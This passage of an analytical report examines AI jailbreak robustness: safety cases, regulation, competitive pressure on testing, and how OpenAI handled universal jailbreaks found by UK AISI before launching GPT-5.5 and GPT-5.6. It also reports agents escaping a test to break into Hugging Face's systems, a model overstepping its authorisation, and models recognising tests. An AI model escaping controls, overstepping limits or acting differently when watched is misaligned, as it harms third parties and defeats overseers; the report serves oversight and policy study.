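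The case also depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as it does after release. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues could argue that language models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. That premise needs fresh evidence for each new model, especially now that OpenAI has reported more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises when it is being tested.

### How quickly the developer must respond

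A safety case based only on tests before launch would become outdated as soon as someone found a better attack. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, a hypothetical developer therefore keeps testing after release. Red-teamers can spend months looking for weaknesses, and they can search social media for jailbreaks or buy them on black markets, as real attackers might. The developer retrains its safeguards on newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours. If it expects the risk to rise above the limit, it must bring the risk back down within a month, restricting access to the model if nothing else works.

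They chose one month arbitrarily, but they show how to check whether it is short enough. In their simulation, a universal jailbreak defeats all the safeguards while attackers are at various stages of their attempts. Risk takes time to reach its new level because most attackers still need time to finish. With the example settings, risk took three months to cross the limit, so a developer that responded within one month would have time to spare.

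This is a sensible way to release a model whose safeguards will probably fail at some point. The developer has to show that it can notice a universal jailbreak and react before many people have used it to do serious harm, but it doesn't have to prove that none exists.

The same reasoning works much less well for cyberattacks, where one working exploit may be enough. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their case is hard to make when a few requests can cause significant harm, and that a developer probably couldn't react in time. A safety case for cyberattacks would have to rely more on safeguards that stop the first request, or on limiting what the public version can do.

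The reasoning doesn't work at all for published weights, which the developer can't recall. Clymer and colleagues left open-weight models out of their example.

Developers are still some way from publishing cases like this. In September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* and said it was working on a framework for them. Its guidelines were for training, where the main worry is what the model itself might do, and not for resistance to jailbreaks after release. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI said in November that its safety-case process would slow releases but make the company more confident about going ahead.

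### The argument from added capability

All of these methods assess how much a model adds to an attacker's chances. By this reasoning, a jailbreak matters only to the extent that it gives the attacker more than other available tools do. If someone can get the same malware from a free model with no safeguards, blocking the request on a hosted model won't prevent the attack and may inconvenience an honest programmer.

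This is hard to dispute as a way of deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, and Anthropic already uses it to decide which flaw-finding requests Fable 5 should block. But the argument assumes that the alternative is just as good and that the attacker can use it. A novice may not know which free model to download, or may not have a computer that can run it. A hosted model could help a novice a lot by correcting their mistakes, even if it reveals no secret information.

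A more serious objection, for both hosted and open-weight models, is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose a company approves any model that adds less than $100 million of expected damage a year to whatever is already available. It could release six models that each add $60 million, and all would pass even though they add $360 million together. If the company instead measured against the world before the first release, the second model would fail, because the first two together add $120 million.

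OpenAI warns that distillation can pass a protected model's skills to one without safeguards, so safeguards don't necessarily stop the baseline from rising. Once such an unprotected copy is in circulation, a jailbreak of the original adds less risk than before. The original model's developer could then cite the copy as a reason to worry less about the jailbreak, even though its own release made the copy possible.

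A developer can avoid part of this problem by fixing the date of the comparison. OpenAI's High threshold for biology measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A model can therefore reach either threshold even if its predecessors were nearly as dangerous. But these dates only determine when a developer needs stronger safeguards. When it decides how much risk to accept after that, it can still compare its model with those of other companies. The calculation by Clymer and colleagues has the same weakness, because it compares a release with the existing level of risk.

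Anthropic permits this comparison on certain conditions. If it thinks that AI systems like its own pose a high level of risk across the industry, and it defends its decision partly by saying that its own models add little to that risk, it must publish what it knows about rival models and explain how this affected the decision. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. Anthropic also promises to disclose when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. These rules make the rising baseline of risk visible but don't limit it.

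The usual reply to the objection is that withholding a capability also denies it to defenders. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can help people find and fix security flaws before attackers have equally good tools. If attackers will get these tools eventually, a developer that delays release could waste the time defenders need to prepare.

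This is a good reason to give Astra's full abilities to people who maintain important software, but a much weaker reason to accept jailbreaks in the public version, since a jailbreak gives those abilities to people nobody has vetted. OpenAI's staged release fits the argument better than immediate access for everyone would. However, small companies and volunteer programmers need protection too, and they are the least likely to get through a vetting programme.

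Defenders also have to use the window. OpenAI acknowledges that insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance have persisted for decades. A model can find a flaw in minutes, but the repair may wait for months if nobody has time to test and install it. The delay is usually longer in biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than patching a program. The reply is therefore strongest for cyber capabilities that help with repair, and weakest where attackers can act on the model's answers much faster than defenders can.

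### What the law requires before release

The law in Europe and the United States mostly lets developers decide what risk may remain. It can require them to test a model and explain their decision, but the main laws don't set how many attacks a model must resist.

| Law | Adversarial testing | Disclosure | Outside access | Robustness threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with its code of practice | Required | Reports to the EU's AI Office | The code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions | No figure |
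| California's SB 53 | Not specifically required | Public framework, and a report with each new model | Developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Not specifically required | Public safety protocols, and reports of incidents | Not required | None |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating resistance to jailbreaks. Its Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their developers must carry out and document adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025.

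Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Those who sign it agree to give the AI Office a report on the model's risks. They also agree to use qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable. They must make their safeguards sufficiently robust against attacks such as jailbreaking, and go ahead only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. But each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the code lets a regulator inspect the company's judgement without setting a common limit.

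California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) relies more on public disclosure. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far they involved outside evaluators, though they don't have to involve any. The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

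A developer that publishes a modest framework and keeps to it is therefore in a safer legal position than one that promises a lot and falls short. This makes the content of the frameworks more important. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, partly because new laws increasingly use these documents to hold companies to account.

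A company's legal framework and its release rules may be separate documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the requirements in California and the EU, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its decisions. The *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the two may define catastrophic risk differently and that OpenAI's own rules sometimes go beyond the law. Anthropic also addresses legal requirements in separate documents. A state may find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary document.

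California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". In that breach, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into another company's systems. The case could affect how courts view a developer's safety decisions, but a claim about agents escaping control differs from one about customers jailbreaking a product.

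New York's legislature originally passed a stronger release rule in the RAISE Act, which would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended Act follows California's approach more closely, requiring developers to publish safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The original rule would have given courts a reason to examine residual risk directly, but they would still have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant for a model that someone can always jailbreak.

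The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. OpenAI says it agreed under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls, and in November it signed agreements with the outside organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They get access to some of the same internal material as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. Apollo's team of six will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

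This is much deeper access than most outside testers get. But the first assessments mainly test whether models might work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice, so they may reveal little about how easily a customer could jailbreak the finished product. thezvi argues that the arrangement falls short of an earlier pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. Independent assessments like these do not require a company to reach any particular robustness score.

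OpenAI has itself asked for international standards with "agreed-upon baselines for the rigor of technical safeguards", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that by 1 December 2026, OpenAI had also proposed requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes an agreed level of capability. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce this. For the first such level, OpenAI suggests judging whether people can still monitor what the models are doing, which is different from whether attackers can jailbreak them.

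## Competition, and the time and money for robustness

Developers are largely free under the law to decide how much time and staff to spend on making a model resist attacks. Each extra week before launch costs revenue and may let a rival launch first, while much of the benefit goes to people who never learn that an attack on them failed. Economists have modelled a company that can sell a flawed product now and patch it later, and AI researchers have modelled teams that cut precautions in a race to finish first.

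### Selling first and patching later

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a software company that chooses when to release a product with bugs and how much to spend on fixing them afterwards. A patch costs about the same to write however many people install it, and copies cost almost nothing, whereas a carmaker with a faulty brake has to repair every car. A software company that expects many customers therefore has an incentive to release early with more bugs and fix them once the market has grown. The more it invests in patching, the earlier it can release.

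In the model from the 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later*, a software company without competitors releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. Arora and colleagues found in 2003 that when two companies compete, the one whose product is worth more to customers releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, and it spends more on patches to make up for them.

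*Patching the Cloud* (2015) applies this kind of model to software that the seller runs on its own computers, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their main models. Such a seller bears more of the cost of defects, yet it makes the most profit by releasing even earlier, with more defects, and fixing a smaller share of them.

Early release also gives the company free testers. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, assume that a product has B bugs, that people have found D of them so far, and that they find more at the rate

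dD/dt = δ(B − D)

Before release, δ, the rate at which the remaining bugs are found, depends on the company's own testers. After release, it is the number of users, times the share who send error reports, times what each of them contributes. Suppose the company's testers find 5% of the remaining bugs each week. If two million people use the product, 5% of them send reports, and each reporter finds 0.0002% of the remaining bugs a week, then users find 20% a week, four times the company's own rate. But the company loses goodwill when users run into bugs, and loses it faster the more bugs and users it has. A buggy product also attracts users more slowly.

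The patching argument only partly fits hosted AI models. A developer can change a classifier for every user at once, but jailbreaks aren't a fixed set that shrinks with each fix. Error-reporting software can send a crash to the company automatically, while someone who finds a jailbreak may prefer to use or sell it rather than report it. Patches can also cause more false refusals, as Anthropic's fix for Fable 5 did, and the harm from these grows with the number of users.

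Ordinary software bugs and jailbreaks differ most in whom they harm. A bug mainly harms customers, who can demand a lower price or buy something else. When a customer jailbreaks a model, the customer is the attacker, and the victim may never have bought anything from the developer. A monopolist that releases ordinary software too late could therefore still release a model with weak safeguards too early.

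FAR.AI's comparison of four models also fits poorly with the result for two companies. That result implies that more capable models should launch with more flaws, but Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were the hardest to jailbreak and among the most capable models on sale. However, FAR.AI tested products that were already on the market, so early patches may have made them harder to jailbreak than they were at launch.

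### When safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so more safety makes a team slower. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

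A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. The value of μ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is small, the teams have similar abilities and the least careful one is likely to win.

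Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss, at

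s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, and with μ and e both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of a disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team always wins and has to be only fast enough to stay ahead. It chooses

s = Δ/e

where Δ is its lead over the second team. A team with no lead takes no precautions at all. The following table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ set to 1.

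| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% risk of disaster | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and having fewer teams usually does too. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend that teams build trust, share technology or merge. They were surprised to find that information increases the danger, and that teams are always safest when they know nothing about any team's capability, including their own. Adding teams can lower the risk in one situation, when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

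AI companies sell their models and outsiders test them, so rivals know a good deal about each other, and the last column is probably the closest to their situation. Much of the rest of the imagined race doesn't match that situation. The race has one prize and then ends, while real developers release a new model every few months and share the market. Only the winner's safety matters in the race, but someone who wants to misuse a chatbot can choose whichever capable model is easiest to jailbreak, even if its developer is in fourth place. Safety work also doesn't have to slow development by an equal amount, because some engineers can build classifiers while others are still training the model. And a jailbreak usually does limited harm, and the developer can respond afterward.

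The percentages are therefore not forecasts, but the same mechanism can leave each company with weaker safeguards than it would choose if it could be sure that the others would be equally careful.

### A four-week delay

An example with invented figures shows how the two kinds of incentive combine. Suppose a developer could spend four more weeks strengthening a model's safeguards before launch. The delay would cost the developer $200 million in revenue. It would also reduce expected losses from attacks by $90 million for the developer, through fewer lawsuits and lost customers, and by $180 million for everyone else.

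| Millions of dollars | No patching after launch | Patching secures half the savings anyway |
|---|---|---|
| What the delay saves the company | 90 | 45 |
| What the delay saves others | 180 | 90 |
| Total savings from the delay | 270 | 135 |
| Revenue lost through the delay | 200 | 200 |

Without patching, the company launches because waiting would lose it $110 million, even though waiting would have gained society $70 million. If the company can secure half of the savings by patching after launch, the delay saves society only another $135 million, so its $200 million cost isn't worthwhile for either the company or society. On these figures, waiting no longer benefits society once patching can secure about 26% of the savings.

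A developer can honestly use this to argue for early release when harm builds up slowly. For cyberattacks, one working exploit may be enough, so the right share for patching may be close to zero. That share affects the result more than fairly large errors in the revenue figure do.

The developer's lost revenue is also a crude measure of the loss to society. If half of the $200 million would go to a rival with an equally good product, society loses only about $100 million, and the delay is worthwhile again even with patching. But if the rival's model is easier to jailbreak, some attackers will switch too, and the delay will save less. In either case, the company still loses the full $200 million, and more if the customers stay with the rival.

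### Reports of rushed tests at OpenAI

Most of the evidence that competition has shortened safety testing comes from anonymous sources. In July 2024, three anonymous people told the Washington Post, in a story the Sun Journal reprinted, that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests for GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

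A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous, confirmed that the tests took a single week. He said this was enough time to complete them, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the team was rethinking its approach. The team had rehearsed in the weeks before, and had agreed with OpenAI's executives to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o if the tests found anything alarming. OpenAI's spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners" and had committed to allowing more time in future.

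The two sides therefore agreed on how long the tests took but not on whether that was long enough. The tests covered dangerous capabilities, not resistance to jailbreaks, and employees expected GPT-4o to pass. Rushing a capability test can still weaken a model's protection, because developers use the results to decide which safeguards the model needs. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on long-term risks, resigned within days of the launch. He wrote under his own name that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which supports the general complaint but not any detail about the tests.

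The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testing time had shrunk further. According to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), eight people, some on OpenAI's staff and some at outside testers, said they had "just days" for work that used to take several months. Testers had found some of GPT-4's problems only after two months. The Decoder reported that GPT-4 had six months of testing while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had days, and that the sources attributed the change to pressure from Meta, Google and xAI. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) also covered the story, but all three outlets were retelling the Financial Times report, so they count as one piece of evidence. When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework.

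METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, supported part of the story on the record. According to All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, METR wrote in a blog post that it had tested o3 in a fairly short time and with only simple agent software, and that longer tests generally find more. Because METR was describing its own work, its post is stronger evidence than the anonymous accounts that testing time was short, but it isn't evidence of why.

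Documents from 2026 give a more mixed picture. The private firms that attacked GPT-5.6 got access just over five weeks before OpenAI published the system card, but UK AISI ran out of time for some of its tests on Astra. The number of days is a worse measure of effort than it was for GPT-4, because programs now do much of the attacking. A thousand chips could finish OpenAI's 200,000 GPU-hours of attacks on Astra in a little over eight days. Human attackers can't speed up as easily, since they need time to learn how a new system behaves and to think of unusual attacks. A developer that cuts a test from two months to one week may therefore run just as many automated attacks but lose most of what its human testers would have found. Developers also need time to make repairs and check that they work.

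### What the companies have written about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company may lower its own requirements if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI has to confirm that the rival has done this and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also has to announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

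The clause applies the argument from added capability to OpenAI's own requirements. But having safeguards "stronger than the rival's" can require very little. Grok 4.5 was so easy to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests that a company could weaken its own safeguards a great deal and still have stronger ones than Grok's. The real limit on the clause is the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met, though it has promised to say so publicly if it uses the clause.

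Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

This closely resembles the race in which everyone knows everyone's capabilities and the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. The change can be defended on the same grounds as OpenAI's clause: if a careful company stops and a careless one continues, the public gets the careless company's model. But the change also removes the promise in a close race, where it would have mattered most because companies are then most tempted to go on without adequate safeguards. If all the leading companies adopted such a rule and none was ahead, none would have to stop.

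These clauses are better evidence of competitive pressure than the anonymous accounts, since the companies published them. They show that OpenAI and Anthropic consider their rivals when they write their rules, but not that either company has released a particular model with weaker safeguards because of a rival. A pledge to pause development also covers far more than jailbreaks.

### Money and time spent on safety anyway

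Anthropic's preparation of Fable 5 suggests that competition doesn't simply push safeguards down. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from several other teams, leaving fewer people for other projects, and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cyber safeguards. It didn't publish the number of people involved. Moving them so late also suggests that Anthropic added people to avoid delaying the launch.

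Anthropic also held back the technology underlying Fable 5. When it first previewed its Mythos-class models, it said wider access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In testing, Mythos took only 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. Fable 5 was the version Anthropic considered safe enough for the public.

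The safeguards therefore let Anthropic offer the model to everyone instead of only to vetted partners. An engineer who improved a classifier brought the launch closer, an effect that neither economic model includes. This incentive exists only if the developer has already decided, or a government has made clear, that the model can't go on general sale without safeguards. It also rewards safeguards that are good enough to permit a launch, and a company under pressure may lower that standard.

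Developers can also avoid choosing between delay and weak protection by blocking a whole subject, as Anthropic did with biology on Fable 5. This lets them release the model sooner, but people who work in that subject can't use it for that work.

OpenAI has given up time as well. *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in August 2026 in reinforcement learning meant for deployment, and a hold on the company's largest planned training run until 28 August. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October.

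Neither the August holds nor the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra was about jailbreaks. The holds came after OpenAI's own agents breached Hugging Face, and were meant to tighten security around models still in development. OpenAI shelved Astra because, in internal tests, it did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. This is an alignment failure, in which a model does something nobody asked for and no attacker is involved. OpenAI could also limit what it lost by shelving the model, since it released GPT-6.2 in November.

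These cases show that a leading developer will sometimes accept a delay while its rivals keep going. But OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. One plausible reason for the difference is that a developer can change a classifier within days of launch, whereas a model that oversteps its authority may need retraining. That would fit the patching model, in which a company delays a launch unless it thinks it can fix the problem later, better than the race.

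### Customers who want fewer refusals

A developer might weaken its safeguards because customers dislike them, even if it isn't racing a rival to launch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that, just after launch, asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" was enough to move a user to a weaker model. Another safeguard silently limited help with building advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected it to affect only about 0.03% of traffic. Users still objected so strongly that, a day after the launch, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and made the restriction visible.

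Anthropic kept the restriction but changed how it worked in response to complaints. It narrowed the biology blocks in August and adjusted its safeguards again in September with Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that this could become the pattern for new models, which now have to address customers' concerns as well as be more intelligent. The September release also included new privacy protections for businesses.

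Customers notice when a model wrongly refuses their requests, but they rarely notice when the developer stops a jailbreak. In a competitive market, a developer therefore loses more business, at least at first, by blocking too much than by blocking too little. Building a better classifier takes time and skilled staff, while lowering the sensitivity of an existing one takes almost no time or staff. A company that is losing customers to a more permissive rival has an obvious reason to lower the sensitivity.

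Companies have a commercial incentive to protect against prompt injection, by contrast, because the customer is the victim. A business that connects an agent to its email has good reason to ask how often attackers succeed, and to choose a competitor if the rate is too high. OpenAI offered Lockdown Mode, which restricts some features, to organisations first, presumably because it expected some of them to want it. Competition may therefore improve protection against prompt injection much more than protection against jailbreaks. This depends on customers being able to compare products, which is hard while companies test in different ways.

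### What liability rewards

A developer has more reason to care about victims who aren't its customers if it has to pay for their losses. In the example of the four-week delay without patching, waiting saves the company $90 million but makes it give up $200 million, a net loss of $110 million. If courts made it pay at least $110 million of the $180 million in losses that would otherwise fall on others, it would no longer lose money by waiting.

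How well liability works depends on details that are hard to settle for AI. *The effect of liability and patch release on software security* models a software monopolist and finds that liability's effect on security depends heavily on how much losses vary across customers. A court would also have to connect an attack to a particular chatbot's answer, which may be difficult if the attacker used several tools. The paper finds that patching improves security more dependably, as long as patches cost little for customers to install or for the company to develop. Hosted models meet that condition because their customers don't have to install anything.

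Liability can also discourage a company from finding out about its own weaknesses. AI Frontiers cites legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers may avoid documenting risks because such a record "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". A company that receives a jailbreak report and does nothing is in a worse position in court than one that never acknowledged the report. Developers also like to advertise that their models withstood outside attackers, which gives them a reason to rate a successful attack as minor.

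Both points are arguments about incentives, and the AI Frontiers article offers little direct evidence that a developer has kept quiet for legal reasons. One of the article's two writers, Adam Gleave, runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and stands to benefit from more outside testing. OpenAI's system cards also describe universal jailbreaks that outsiders found, which is hard to reconcile with a general policy of leaving no record. Fear of lawsuits could more easily lead developers to leave out details, such as how long a reported attack kept working.

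OpenAI has shown that it takes the risk of liability seriously. In April 2026 it testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm caused with advanced AI. Anthropic lobbied against the bill from the start, and a spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". OpenAI withdrew its support after public criticism. A law like SB 3444 would have reduced the $90 million that the company in the four-week example stood to save by waiting, giving it more reason to launch at once.

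## What happened to attacks found before launch

OpenAI's system cards describe several attacks that testers found before a launch and how the company responded. In most cases, OpenAI changed its safeguards and then released the model. It has rarely published a later test by the same outside testers to show that the change worked.

By launch, a reported attack can be in one of four states. The developer may have blocked that particular attack, or made the whole class of attacks harder, so that finding a similar one takes much more time. It may have changed its safeguards without publishing a test of the change, which leaves the fix unverified. Or it may have reported no fix.

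Blocking one jailbreak can do very little to slow down the search for another. Suppose 100 similar jailbreaks work on a model, all equally hard to find, and an expert needs six hours on average to find one. If the developer blocks the one the expert reports, finding one of the other 99 takes about six hours and four minutes. To make the search take 40 times as long, the developer would have to block 97 or 98 of the 100. In practice, some jailbreaks are easier to find than others, so blocking the easiest ones slows the search more than in this example. But a developer can't tell from one blocked attack how many are left.

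### Joint tests in 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, UK AISI and its American counterpart published a joint pre-deployment evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that UK AISI found several ways to jailbreak the model into giving dangerous answers, but it gives no figure for the effort required and mentions no fix.

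In September 2025, OpenAI described its joint testing with UK AISI and CAISI. It had recently launched GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent, which could operate a computer for its user. According to the summary in BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), CAISI looked for weaknesses in ChatGPT agent that could affect the system's security or its users' safety. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some of which led to software fixes or to changes in policies and classifiers. OpenAI also used universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found to measure improvements to its monitoring, so it retested at least some of the attacks itself.

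The reports that led to no change may have described minor problems or repeated one another, or OpenAI may have left working attacks in place. BrainAI Pro also doesn't separate reports that arrived before a launch from those that arrived after, so this early record doesn't show what OpenAI knew on launch day.

### GPT-5.5 and the check that failed

The record is much clearer for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April 2026. Before the launch, UK AISI's experts spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for cyber requests. OpenAI says the jailbreak drew prohibited answers to every malicious cyber query the company had supplied, including in multi-turn agentic tasks, but doesn't say how many queries there were. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the same result from UK AISI's side.

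OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times and gave UK AISI a version to test again. A configuration problem in that version kept UK AISI from checking whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI launched the model without that check, and the model's card doesn't explain what the problem was or why the company didn't wait.

Rerunning a finished attack usually takes far less time than inventing it, so UK AISI could probably have retested this jailbreak within a day of getting a correct version. A retest would have shown only whether OpenAI had fixed this jailbreak. UK AISI would have needed another round of attacks to learn whether similar jailbreaks had become harder. The fix may well have worked, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 without outside evidence that it did.

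OpenAI had better evidence about the attacks its other outside testers found. In cyber, their campaigns helped confirm that later safeguards resisted strategies the testers had already used. In biology, persistent experts could get harmful answers from the model itself, but the classifier that reviews its answers caught the most serious attacks. OpenAI reports that in both fields the safeguards it launched with blocked every verified, high-severity jailbreak from these campaigns. It doesn't say how many attacks it excluded as unverified or less severe.

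### New jailbreaks in every round for GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published on 26 June, announced that the company would first release the model to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request. General release followed on 9 July, which gave OpenAI another 13 days to block attacks before the public could try them.

OpenAI's own search for universal jailbreaks used over 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single chip. OpenAI tested its best jailbreak on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, to see how useful it would be to an attacker. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model still completed 10.0%. The safeguards had stopped about 88% of the tasks it could otherwise have completed,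 but the rest had got past every layer. After further changes, the completion rate under this attack fell to 0%.

That is the best-documented fix for a single attack in OpenAI's system cards, because the company gives success rates from before and after the change and tested the whole system. The results don't cover other attacks, such as the universal cyber jailbreaks that UK AISI kept finding within hours, even as OpenAI changed its safeguards in response. Some of these jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks such as finding flaws and building exploits, and they did not appear to reduce the model's scores on public hacking benchmarks.

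People found in hours what an automated search on this scale had apparently missed, though OpenAI doesn't give the order of events, and UK AISI may have found some of its jailbreaks before the search finished. UK AISI also had information that a criminal wouldn't have. It could read the private reasoning of the model that judges whether an answer is dangerous, knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and immediately saw how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An outsider would probably need longer to find the same jailbreaks, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how much longer.

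OpenAI explains in the same card why it worries most about universal jailbreaks in cyber. Serious help with an attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If the attacker needs a new jailbreak for each exchange, the effort required rises quickly and the quality of the model's work falls. To illustrate with invented numbers, if an attacker gets past the safeguards 90% of the time and a task takes 50 exchanges, the chance of getting through all 50 without a block is about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). An attacker who can retry after a block will do better, but must spend more time and risk a ban. A universal jailbreak removes most of this obstacle. UK AISI's jailbreaks were universal, the kind OpenAI most wanted to prevent.

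OpenAI's card doesn't report that UK AISI tested the last fixes for these jailbreaks, so the fixes remain unverified. UK AISI, which knew these attacks best, warned that it expected similar ones.

OpenAI did not publish the number of rounds or how long UK AISI needed in each. Those times could have shown whether attacks of this class were becoming harder to find. If they had risen from three hours to 15 and then 60, for example, OpenAI's changes would have been doing more than removing one attack at a time, which would not have been the case if they had stayed at about five hours.

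OpenAI also gives no number for the private firms' findings, but says it mitigated all of them. The private firms and UK AISI had similar access to the safeguards, so access probably doesn't explain why OpenAI describes the fixes differently. UK AISI may have been better at finding new attacks, or may have kept looking until closer to the launch.

OpenAI's tests of its monitoring also showed a weakness in cyber. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the whole system flagged 94.8% of the high-risk material in biology but only 80.6% in cyber. These examples weren't UK AISI's jailbreaks and may differ from them in difficulty, but the result is consistent with the institute's findings.

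### GPT-6 Astra and later models

OpenAI reports that two months later, in benchmark tests of GPT-6 Astra, none of its systematic variations on established attacks produced a successful exploit. Testing variations is more informative than replaying old jailbreaks, because a developer can block an attack's exact form and still miss a slightly changed version. The result is some evidence that OpenAI had made known classes of attack harder to use, although the company chose the variations itself.

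The old jailbreaks that OpenAI replayed may have included those that UK AISI had reported for GPT-5.6. But OpenAI replayed them on a model other than GPT-5.6 and counted only qualifying exploits, so an attack could have drawn out some prohibited help without counting as a success.

When Astra launched, OpenAI was still testing its mitigations for new jailbreaks that its own searches had found. Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, and said in the same post that a new wave of red-teaming was still under way. Unlike with GPT-5.6, OpenAI hasn't published attack success rates from before and after these fixes, so outsiders can't check how well the fixes work.

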